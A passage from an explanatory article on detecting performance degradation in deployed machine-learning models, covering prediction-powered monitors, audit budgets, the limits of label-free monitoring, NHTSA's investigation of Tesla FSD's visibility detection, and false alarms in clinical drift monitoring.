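Adding the synthetic labels makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the long-run error rate is 16% by the real labels and 12% by the synthetic ones, and that 10% of answers are wrong by both. The 50 real labels alone give a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. The combined estimate reduces it to 4.1, about what 80 real labels alone would give. Setting $\eta$ to its best value, about 0.73, reduces it to 3.9.

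Bad synthetic labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. If the synthetic errors were unrelated to the real ones, the standard error at $\eta = 1$ would be 7.0 points, which is worse than ignoring the synthetic labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculate $\eta$ from a window of recent data, which moves it toward zero when the synthetic labels are uninformative. The estimate stays unbiased as long as $\eta$ depends only on earlier data and the labeled cases come from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones. The second condition fails if, for example, doctors label mainly the cases they find suspicious.

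The monitor puts these estimates into the same kind of confidence sequence as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and has the same false-alarm guarantee, however good or bad the synthetic labels are. But the alarm comes only moderately sooner, partly because the estimate for a single time step can lie anywhere between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. At $\eta = 1$ that range is three times as wide as the range of a real error, and the confidence bounds have to allow for it.

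Zhang and colleagues tested a prediction-powered monitor on images with increasing noise, using one real label and 15 unlabeled cases per step. The running risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor with only the real labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

They also monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered increasingly difficult questions. The running risk passed the limit at step 280, but with real labels alone the alarm came at about step 530, a delay of about 250 steps. With an adaptive $\eta$, synthetic labels from a 3-billion-parameter model led to an alarm at step 509. Labels from GPT-4.1, the better labeling model, led to one at step 450, which cut the delay to 170 steps. Most of these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false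 alarm, which is probably more than a hospital would accept. Allowing a smaller chance would lengthen all the delays.

The deployed model can also supply its own synthetic labels, but only with a suitable loss. If the loss only counts wrong answers, it is always zero, because the model's predictions always match its own labels. A squared loss on the model's probabilities still reflects its confidence. In the image test, this raised the alarm at about step 760 instead of 790.

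### Spending a label budget

Zhang and colleagues' monitor receives labels at a fixed rate. An operator who can order a label at any time may do better by choosing when to audit a case, meaning to obtain its true label. In a November 2026 paper, Cao worked out how quickly such a scheme can detect harm. The budget limits $b$, the share of cases the operator audits while the model is performing acceptably, but the operator may audit every case once there are signs of harm.

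Many schemes choose audits only from the results of past audits. For these, Cao proved that the worst-case delay, to first order, is at least

$$\frac{\log A}{h(r)} + \frac{1}{b}$$

The first term is the time needed to accumulate evidence, as in control charts. $A$ sets the false-alarm limit, and $h(r)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new error rate $r$ and the highest acceptable one. The second term is the wait for the next label. Until that label arrives, the scheme has no data that could reveal the change, however its audits are planned. The two terms add because evidence starts to accumulate only after the wait.

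With a 1% label rate, the wait is about 100 cases. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 10%, the true rate jumps to 20% and $A$ is one million. Gathering enough evidence then takes about 310 more cases, for a total of at least about 410. These numbers are rough, because the formula is exact only in the limit of rare labels and rare false alarms.

An operator who audits every hundredth case will be far slower, because the evidence still takes about 310 labels, and collecting them takes 31,000 cases. A scheme can approach the bound only if it detects early signs of trouble and switches to auditing every case. Cao's version audits in bursts, stopping when the results look good and then pausing long enough to stay within the budget.

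Suppose a burst averages five audits and is followed by a pause of about 495 cases. If each burst after a harmful change has a one-in-five chance of turning into permanent auditing, the switch takes five bursts on average, or about 2,500 cases. Cao leaves open whether any scheme of this kind can reach the bound.

Inputs are available without labeling, so they can be used to end the pause early. Cao's input trigger compares the average input in each block of cases with the reference data. If a block looks shifted, every case in the next block is labeled. At a 1% budget, the operator sets the trigger so that only 1% of unshifted blocks set it off. The alarm depends only on labels, so a benign input shift can't cause false alarms beyond the guaranteed limit. If a harmful change also shifts the inputs, the trigger saves at least the wait of $1/b$.

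With a 1% budget on the census income data, the input-triggered scheme detected harmful shifts in three states after an average of 1,063 to 2,030 cases. The best of three label-only schemes took about 3.5 times as long. At a 0.2% budget, the input-triggered scheme was only slightly slower than at 1%, while the best label-only scheme took 12 to 13 times as long.

The input trigger is nearly useless if the inputs stay the same. Cao also raised the error rate by changing the outcomes without changing the inputs. At the 1% budget, a label-only scheme detected this after about 4,900 cases. With the input trigger, 153 of 500 runs had no alarm after 200,000 cases. A hybrid that splits the budget between the two schemes took about 9,600 cases. On the harmful shifts that moved the inputs, the hybrid was about as fast as the input trigger.

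A benign shift creates the opposite problem, too many label requests, because the labeling budget applies only to data like the reference data. In Washington, DC, where the income model made fewer errors than in California, the input trigger requested more than 99.7% of all labels. At that rate, a service that handles 1,000 cases a day and planned to audit 10 would have to audit almost all of them until the shift ended. In Alaska, the hybrid also requested nearly every label. One variant that resets after labels confirm that the risk is acceptable reduced the labeling in DC, but Cao tested it only on the income task.

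The operator can instead cap the audit rate, but this slows detection. With a cap of 10%, collecting the 310 labels in the earlier example would take about 3,100 cases.

Auditing also requires that someone can produce the label on demand. If a model predicts the diagnosis a woman will receive in two years, a radiologist can reread her mammogram today but can't yet provide that label. For outcomes like this, an audit provides an expert's opinion, which is a proxy for the label, though usually a better one than the model's confidence.

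### Comparing the methods

The label-free methods in the table share one failure that it leaves out: they cannot detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same.

| Method | Real labels needed in use | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | None | The reference threshold still matches the error rate | New subpopulations appear, or the genuine cues weaken |
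| Trained error estimator | None | Wrongly flagged cases don't become more common | A benign shift brings cases the estimator distrusts, or the model makes errors of a kind the estimator can't recognize |
| D3M | None | More disagreement means more errors | The deployed model is right where others disagree, or is poorly trained to begin with |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A few in every period | Labeled cases are representative of the rest | Labels come late or mainly from suspicious cases; poor synthetic labels bring little or no gain in speed |
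| Audits chosen from past labels | A small share, then all once harm is suspected | Labels are available on request | Labels are so rare that the wait of about $1/b$ is too long |
| Audits triggered by inputs | A small share, then all while inputs look shifted | Harmful shifts move the inputs; labels are available on request | Inputs stay the same, or a benign shift uses up the budget |
| Hybrid of both audit schemes | A small share, then all when either scheme reacts | Labels are available on request | A benign shift uses up the budget; detection is slower if the inputs stay the same |

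## Degradation that the monitor's inputs do not show

No label-free monitor, whatever proxy it uses, can detect degradation that occurs because the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose two clinics use the same model to decide which patients need treatment for high blood pressure, and see the same kinds of patients in the same proportions. One clinic follows the guideline in force when developers trained the model, and the model errs on 10% of its patients. The other has adopted a guideline with a lower treatment threshold. The model errs on 30% of its patients, because many of those it classifies as not needing treatment now count as needing it.

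Everything that a label-free monitor can compute from the patients' data, including the answers of other models, has the same distribution in both clinics. If $T$ is the time of the first alarm, then for every number of cases $m$

$$P_{\text{new}}(T \le m) = P_{\text{old}}(T \le m)$$

An alarm would be correct only at the clinic with the new guideline, but the monitor is equally likely to raise one at either clinic. If the operator limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, the chance of ever detecting the extra errors is also at most 1%. More patients, a larger monitor or random choices inside the monitor would not help, because none of these depends on the guideline.

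This two-worlds argument also applies when the inputs change. If both clinics start to receive older patients, a monitor can detect the change but not whether the model's answers for those patients are correct. For any stream of inputs, the same unlabeled data is in principle compatible with every error rate from 0% to 100%, because the correct answers could match all, some or none of the model's.

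Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. Knowing the exact distribution of the old inputs and labels, and that of the new inputs, is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. The assumptions about the shift must also leave only one possibility for the new relation between input and label, $p(y\mid x)$. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data, so no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift without assuming something about the classifier.

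### Assumptions that make the risk identifiable

Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same inputs imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift. The flu classifier from earlier sections illustrates this with simpler numbers. Suppose it flags every patient with a high fever and uses no other information. A high fever occurs in 60% of patients with flu and 5% of those without it. In the reference data, 10% of patients have flu, so 10.5% have a high fever and the model misclassifies 8.5%. One month, the share of patients with a high fever rises to 16%.

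- If the flu season has begun, this is label shift. The share of patients with flu has doubled to 20%, and the error rate is 12%.
- If a neighboring clinic has started to send over its feverish patients, this is covariate shift. The share of feverish patients who have flu is still 57%, and the error rate is 10.6%.

With a tolerance of three points, the limit is 11.5%. The flu season is therefore a harmful shift and the referrals are benign, but a monitor that measures only how many patients have a fever can't tell them apart.

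An operator who knows which kind of shift has occurred can calculate the new error rate by reweighting the reference cases. Under covariate shift, each case gets the weight $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, so feverish patients count 1.52 times and the others 0.94 times. Under label shift, the weight is $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$, so flu patients count twice and the others 0.89 times. The operator can find the new share of flu patients without labels, because 20% is the only share that would produce fevers in 16% of patients.

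Reweighting for covariate shift also requires the reference data to include the kinds of input that now occur. If a driving system's reference data contain no fog, there are no foggy cases to weight more heavily.

A weaker assumption is that no combination of input and label has become more than $B$ times as common as before. The risk is an average over those combinations, so it can rise at most $B$-fold. With $B = 2$ and an old error rate of 10%, the new rate is at most 20%. This is only a worst case, so an operator who tolerates a rise of five points still couldn't tell whether the shift is harmful.

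The operator can't confirm any of these assumptions from the unlabeled data and needs outside information to justify them, such as knowing that flu is going around.

A model cannot fully avoid the problem by listing several possible answers when the right one is unclear. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved that this caution has an unavoidable drawback. They require the list to include the correct label for a set share of the cases in every class, say 90%.

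Suppose 5% of a hospital's chest radiographs come from a new portable machine, and another 5% come from older machines and show pneumonia. In the extreme, either none or all of the portable radiographs show pneumonia, and the images look the same in both cases. To catch 90% of the pneumonia cases either way, the model has to list pneumonia for at least 80% of the portable radiographs. If none of those patients has pneumonia, at least 4% of the hospital's radiographs carry a needless warning.

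The result holds for any label-free rule, including one that makes random choices. A model could always meet the requirement by listing every label for every image, but those lists would be useless. Han and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a limit like $B$.

### What learned features lose

Many monitors don't use the raw inputs but the features that the model computes from them. This can make a shift easier to find, since a photograph contains millions of numbers and a monitor can't estimate their joint distribution. But features can't contain more evidence of a shift than the inputs do. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the input distributions before and after the change, and $\phi$ is the function that turns inputs into features, then

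$$D\left(\phi(P_1)\,\|\,\phi(P_0)\right) \le D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence per case and determines the detection delay. The inequality holds because the likelihood ratio of a feature value is an average of the likelihood ratios of the inputs that produce it. If some of those inputs have become more common and others rarer, averaging cancels part of the evidence.

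Suppose a network learns to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms in a forest where the shape of the cap is enough to tell them apart. Training rewards only correct answers, so the network may learn features that encode only the cap's shape. A poisonous species then replaces some of the edible mushrooms. It has the same cap but a ring on its stem. The share of mushrooms with a ring rises from 1% to 20%.

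At an average run length of 10,000 cases, the logarithmic rule gives a delay of about 21 mushrooms for a monitor whose inputs show the rings. If the monitor instead has only a feature that responds to 20% of ringed mushrooms and 10% of the others, the share of mushrooms that activate it rises only from 10.1% to 12%, and the delay grows to about 4,900. If the features carry no information about the rings, the divergence is zero and the alarm comes no sooner than a false alarm would, after 10,000 mushrooms on average. Making false alarms rarer then postpones the alarm by the same amount, so the delay has no upper bound.

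This loss is called feature collapse when a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. The photographs have changed, but a monitor that receives only the features cannot detect the change, because the features are the same and only the correct answers differ. The network also classifies the new mushrooms as "edible" with the same confidence as the old ones.

D3M, the monitor that measures disagreement among equally good models, is vulnerable to feature collapse because its alternative models differ from the deployed one only in the last layer. If the earlier layers map a new mushroom to the same features as an edible one, each alternative model gives both the same prediction, so disagreement doesn't rise.

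A model can also be confidently wrong after its features change a great deal. Suppose a model estimates the probability of kidney disease from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = 2(c - 1.5)$ and $c$ is the creatinine level in milligrams per deciliter. For a healthy patient with a level of 1.0, the estimate is 27%. If the laboratory switches to micromoles per liter, the same blood sample gives a reading of 88, and the model's estimate rises to practically 100%.

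Most neural networks can be confident and wrong on inputs far from their training data. A network built from the common ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, is piecewise linear, so its scores grow along straight lines once an input is far enough from the training data in a given direction. Unless two classes tie for the steepest line, the confidence approaches 100% whether or not the answer is correct. Pixel values have a maximum, so an ordinary image can't go arbitrarily far in any direction, but a measurement in the wrong units can.

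Average confidence and average thresholded confidence would both show the change in creatinine units as an improvement. A simple range check on the raw values would catch it at the first patient. Some checks on the inputs themselves are therefore worth keeping, even if a feature-based monitor does better in tests.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers and brakes under human supervision, uses only cameras to perceive the road. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, in mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar from its cars and introduced a degradation detection system to recognize poor visibility and warn the driver. Without radar, this system apparently relies on the same cameras that FSD uses to drive.

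This arrangement can create the two-worlds problem in a single image. A picture of an empty road in thick dust may look the same as a picture of a road where the dust hides a stopped car. But the dust is usually visible, so a check could warn the driver about it even without detecting what is behind it. The regulator is concerned that the system failed to give even this warning in common conditions such as glare and airborne dust.

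Learned features might also make degradation harder to detect. Training a driving network to recognize cars equally well with and without light haze is sensible, but a monitor that uses the network's features would then have less evidence of the haze. No public information shows whether this happened at Tesla.

NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 and counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either didn't detect that poor visibility had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

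Tesla began developing an update to the system on June 28, 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. It probably would not have changed the other six. When NHTSA published the summary in March 2026, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

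NHTSA selected the nine crashes because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often the system fails or how many timely or false warnings it gave. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

Labels can also arrive late. The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, the day before it started work on the update. In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into late crash reports. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes numerous reports from Tesla about crashes that had occurred several months or more earlier. Most of these crashes fell under a rule that required Tesla to report them within one or five days of learning of them.

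NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, defines the "alleged defect" as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA has not made a finding that the defect exists. NHTSA also asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages.

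NHTSA also asks for details of any change since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and of any loss in detection that came with it. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks for the reasons and any safety tests. A driver can miss a quiet alert even if the system detects the problem in time.

Tesla says FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene if needed, as Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters in March 2026. On a call with investors in April 2025, the company said a method it calls direct photon counting had stopped glare from reducing camera performance.

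Tesla's detailed reply to the allegation isn't public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response secret permanently, including its analysis of how effective FSD is, because it said releasing them would help competitors. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

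In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, a step it has to take before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's opening summary for this stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles, adds six incidents for review, and extends the concern to the updated version of the detection system.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the crashes and on changes to reduce false alarms. The investigation was apparently still open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

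### An independent sensor

A monitor can distinguish the two worlds only if it receives a signal that depends on the correct answer in a way its present inputs don't. For the two clinics, the easiest way to get one is to have an employee read new guidelines and tell the operator about them. For a car, the signal can come from a second sensor that fog or glare affects differently.

The delay formula shows how much evidence the second sensor must provide. The driverless car in an earlier example had two seconds, or 20 frames, to raise an alarm. For an average of one false alarm per million frames, $\log\gamma$ is 13.8, so the monitor needs about 0.69 units of evidence per frame. Suppose the camera images provide almost none, and a radar disagrees with the cameras about an object ahead in 1% of frames in good visibility, but in 30% once the cameras have lost a car. Comparing the radar with the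 cameras then provides 0.78 units per frame, enough for an alarm after about 18 frames. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the frames as independent, when successive frames are very similar.

A second sensor costs money in every car and raises its own false alarms. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar makes FSD less safe. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote in a message quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek, a news site critical of Tesla's decision, replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

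Musk's argument is about radar that helps drive the car. If a false radar echo can make a car brake hard on a highway, adding radar may well do harm. A radar used only as a check could alert the driver or slow the car gradually, so a false echo would do less damage. But drivers would still learn to ignore the alerts if many were needless.

NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us," which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document isn't public, but Electrek guesses from its title that it will show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss.

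The driver is already an independent check on FSD. A driver who is watching the road can often see that glare or dust has reduced visibility, even if the car's software does not detect it. But NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to intervene. Drivers can catch these problems only while they are paying attention, which is harder when the system drives well most of the time.

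No sensor is independent of every cause of failure. Fog affects cameras much more than radar, but a power fault or a bad software update could disable both. In the London mammography trial, the human readers gave the team a second signal that didn't depend on the model, but their recall rate had fallen since 2016.

### Audits on a fixed schedule

Where no sensor can supply the missing information, the operator needs labels. To protect against degradation that the monitor's inputs do not show, at least some audits have to cover randomly chosen cases, whether or not the monitor flags them.

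Suppose a monitor labels 90% of cases safe, and the model errs on 2% of them. If the operator audits only the other 10%, the error rate among the "safe" cases could rise to 12%, raising the overall error rate by nine percentage points, and the audits would not detect it. The operator can audit suspicious cases more often and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as every case has some chance of selection and the estimate gives more weight to cases that were less likely to be selected.

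Detection takes longer with a fixed audit schedule. If a model handles 1,000 cases a day and its error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, a CUSUM chart needs about 110 labels to detect the change. Ten random audits a day supply those labels in about 11 days, during which the model makes about 1,100 extra errors. With one audit a day, detection takes nearly four months and the model makes about 11,000 extra errors.

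Small classes need many more audits. Han and colleagues use labeled cases from the new distribution to reset the model's threshold for each class. With ten classes, 90% coverage and at most a 5% chance that any class falls short, they need at least 57 labels per class to set a useful threshold. With 57 labels, the threshold is the highest score among them, where a high score means a poor match. The chance that all 57 scores are too low to give 90% coverage is $0.9^{57}$, or about 0.25%.

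If a class makes up only 1% of cases, the operator has to label about 5,700 random cases to find 57 of that class. Halving the threshold's margin of error takes about four times as many labels. An operator who skips these audits may not notice the failure of a whole class. In Han and colleagues' experiments on action recognition and shifted images, good average coverage sometimes hid severe failures in single classes.

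### Test cases with known answers

An operator can also feed the model cases whose answers are known, such as old mammograms from women whose outcomes doctors have confirmed. If the model is a fixed program that always gives the same output for the same input, its results on these cases should never change. A single difference then proves that the software has changed, without a statistical test or a long wait.

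Stored test cases can't distinguish the two clinics, however. The model gives the same answers to old cases under both guidelines, and if nobody has revised the stored labels, it gets the same score. The test can reveal a change in the model or the software around it, but not a change in the world, such as a different guideline. The labels need regular review, because outdated ones would hide the degradation that the operator is looking for.

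Stored images also bypass the sensor, so to test it the operator has to put something physical in front of it, such as a standard test object in a scanner or a target at a known distance from a car's cameras. This takes the equipment out of service for a while and tests the sensor only under that day's conditions.

Cases with known answers can also be used to test the monitor itself. For a visibility check, these could be recorded drives through fog, glare and dust in which another sensor established where the other vehicles were. If the check misses 5% of dangerous situations, it takes 59 independent test drives to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. NHTSA has asked Tesla for this kind of evidence, including how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in its test data and how many cases its visibility checks missed. It has also asked which low-visibility conditions the system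 can't recognize at all. Tesla can answer that only for the conditions it has thought to test.

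## False alarms when data are dependent, seasonal or changed by the model

A CUSUM chart designed for an average run length of 10,000 cases can raise a false alarm every few hundred cases in a working hospital. The design calculation assumes that cases are independent, the acceptable error rate is constant and known, and the model's answers don't affect the outcomes used to score them. It also covers only one chart, but hospitals often need many. Most of these problems have a standard correction, but it usually delays detection.

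### Errors that come in clusters

Errors cluster when consecutive patients share a scanner, a ward or an outbreak. In the simplest model, first-order correlation, each reading depends directly only on the one before it. If neighboring readings have correlation $\phi$, the variance of a long average exceeds that of independent readings by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 3, so 300 cases reveal as much about the average as 100 independent ones.

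False alarms increase by much more than that. The earlier CUSUM chart tests an error rate of 10% against 20% with a threshold of about 5.7. If the long-run error rate is still 10%, but the model errs 55% of the time after an error and 5% of the time after a correct answer (a correlation of 0.5), the average run length falls from 10,000 cases to roughly 500.

Raising the threshold to about 14.5 restores the run length, but detecting a rise to 20% then takes about 290 cases instead of 110. Even an ideal chart would need about 2.5 times as many cases as it would if they were independent, because each case now supplies 0.0175 units of evidence about the rise instead of 0.0444.

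The usual correction is to predict each reading from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, or residuals. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) explains that if a change affects only the level of a first-order series, its residuals follow the standard model for independent data. However, while the first residual after a jump shows the full change, later ones show less of it. At a correlation of 0.5 they show only half, because the prediction already accounts for the rest. *Comparisons of Control Charts* (Zhang, 1999) notes that a residual chart sometimes detects changes less well than a plain one.

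*The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) also reports slower detection when correlation is stronger, using a chart for the ratio of two measurements. With false alarms held at one per 200 samples, detecting a 5% change in the ratio in one setting took 52 samples at a correlation of 0.1 and 120 at a correlation of 0.7.

The betting test from an earlier section doesn't require independent data, but it doesn't solve this problem either. Its null hypothesis, as Timans and colleagues state it, is that the expected loss, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds a set limit. In the clustered stream, the expected loss is 55% after every error, so the null hypothesis is false even though the long-run error rate is exactly 10%. An alarm would be correct by the test's definition but useless to the hospital. Betting once a day on the day's average error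 rate largely avoids such alarms if the clusters are much shorter than a day.

### A hundred charts at once

A hospital that monitors ten findings at ten sites needs 100 charts. If each has an average run length of 10,000 steps and they are independent, a false alarm will occur about every 100 steps. Setting run lengths chart by chart controls the number of false alarms in a given period, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) suggests that the share of alarms that are false may matter more in practice.

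Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) proved in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that charts with a finite average run length can't limit the share of false reports at every moment an operator might act. Even if nothing changes, such a chart eventually raises an alarm, and every change reported at that moment is false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time. For example, an operator who wants at most 5% false reports within 400 steps sets the level to 0.05/400, or 1 in 8,000 per step.

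Their simpler rule limits the expected number of false reports by multiplying every chart's threshold by the number of charts. With 100 charts, a threshold of 10,000 becomes one million, which increases the CUSUM's delay in the running example from about 110 cases to about 215.

Their second rule limits the share of false reports and lowers the threshold when several charts show evidence together. If a software update degrades ten of the 100 streams, the threshold for reporting all ten is 100,000, which takes about 50 fewer cases to reach. Neither rule requires the streams to be independent, which helps when the same patients appear in several charts. But each chart's guarantee has to hold even for someone who can see all the other charts.

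### Seasons and short baselines

Suppose a model errs on 8% of cases in the summer half of the year and 12% in the winter half, and the operator considers both rates acceptable. In winter, a chart set to the yearly average of 10% would raise a false alarm every 1,700 cases or so on average. With 100 labeled cases a day, that is about 11 false alarms each winter instead of two.

*Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* measured a similar effect on charts designed for an average run length of 400. When the charts did not adjust for known influences on the counts, the average run length fell to between 267 and 296 in two of the three cases tested and rose to about 440 in the third. Adjusting for those influences brought it back to about 400.

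*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard correction, which is to model the value expected given the season and other known causes, then chart the difference between the observed and expected values. Estimating a seasonal pattern takes several years of data, because you can't distinguish a seasonal effect from a one-off event using a single winter. The adjusted chart also doesn't flag a winter rise that matches the expected pattern, so it suits an operator who accepts that rise but not one who wants to prevent it.

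Adjusting for each patient's risk doesn't keep the false-alarm rate constant. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios for a cardiac surgery dataset and found more false alarms when the average risk score was lower. The operator therefore has to recalculate the threshold when the mix of patients changes.

Epidemics are harder to adjust for because they don't follow a calendar. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* tool at 12 US hospitals found COVID-19 in 20.4% of cases evaluated in one week of November 2020 and in 4.8% of those evaluated early the next year, though it selected images differently in the two periods. If a model catches 70% of COVID-19 cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, that fall in prevalence would reduce the share of its flags that are correct from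 64% to 26% without any change in the model.

A small baseline sample can also cause false alarms. If 200 labeled cases give an error rate of 10%, the true rate could easily be 12%, and false alarms would then be as frequent as in the winter example. The upper confidence limit described earlier corrects for this, but it can more than double the delay.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Feng and colleagues discuss a model that warns of acute hypotensive episodes, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. If staff treat a patient after a warning and no episode follows, the model may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked.

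Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would have an episode without treatment. The model flags 100 patients and is right about 50 of them, so it makes 50 false warnings and misses 50 episodes, an error rate of 10%. If staff now treat everyone the model flags and the treatment always works, the 50 correct warnings also look false. The measured error rate rises to 15%, and the CUSUM chart raises an alarm after about 360 patients. Feng and colleagues write that a more effective AI will appear to degrade faster.

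Measuring the baseline after deployment, with treatment already in place, removes this first false alarm. But the error rate then depends on how staff respond to the warnings. If staff start ignoring them, the measured error rate falls back to 10% and the model appears to improve.

Feng and colleagues think the best statistical solution is to withhold the predictions from a random subset of patients. If the hospital withholds them from 5%, it needs 2,200 patients to collect the 110 outcomes unaffected by the predictions that the chart needs to detect a rise to 20%. In this example, five or six of those 110 patients would have an episode that treatment could have prevented, so the ethical objection is serious. The alternative is to estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment, which requires strong assumptions that must hold throughout monitoring.

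Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. The health records company Epic sells a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two county emergency departments, warns that live alerts may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and blood cultures, and that these orders may have influenced the model's score.

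Clinicians' own suspicions can have the same effect. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. A monitor that scores such a model on complete records could report good performance even if the model's predictions mostly reflect what clinicians already suspected.

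### Models that keep adapting

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts to new, unlabeled inputs while in use, for example by changing its parameters to make its answers more confident. This can help under moderate shifts, but it undermines any monitor that relies on a fixed confidence threshold, because confidence may rise when accuracy doesn't.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended the sequential tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas to models that are updated during use. The extended tests check whether the average risk of all the versions used so far exceeds the original model's risk by more than a tolerance. Comparing with the original model prevents a series of small declines in performance from becoming part of the baseline.

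Their monitor needs no labels for the cases it checks in deployment. It follows the flag-based test of Amoukou and colleagues, but flags a case when the model's own uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so it needs no second model. After each model update, the monitor runs the new version on the same 1,000 labeled reference cases and resets the threshold to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

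The earlier test relies on wrong flags not becoming more common. Schirmer and colleagues allow an increase if enough missed errors offset it. This condition held for most of the time in their tests, but checking it in use would still require labels.

The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on severely noisy photographs with every adaptation method tested. It had a five-point tolerance and a 20% limit on the chance of a false alarm. It raised no alarm on clean photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues also made a model collapse by adapting it too fast, until it put every image in the same class. The monitor detected this shortly afterward, even though it relied on the collapsed model's uncertainty.

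The monitor missed severe shifts when it relied on uncertainty to track methods that adapt only the last layer. Measuring how far an image's features lie from the nearest class worked better. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm, and suggest controlling the average run length instead of the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

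### Drift detection in hospitals through COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto. Their most sensitive detector compared samples of 500 images, and the model's outputs for them, with earlier images and outputs. It detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, but the model's average AUC over 14 findings hardly changed.

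If risk is defined by average AUC, this was a false alarm. But COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC could not show whether the model missed it. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and that software may make more errors when the patients change. Kore and colleagues therefore recommend treating such an alarm as a reason to re-evaluate the model, which seems right.

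With samples of 4,000 images, the detector caught a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase for patients over 65 and a 40% increase for male patients. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in male patients. A large hospital may take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one needs months. Kore and colleagues also didn't correct for repeated testing, so their significance level doesn't limit false alarms over time.

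*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and a monitor compared the distribution of the model's outputs with reference data. The monitor detected shifts in patients' age, in where they were admitted from, and in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It found no shift between the sexes or after an upgrade of a third blood test.

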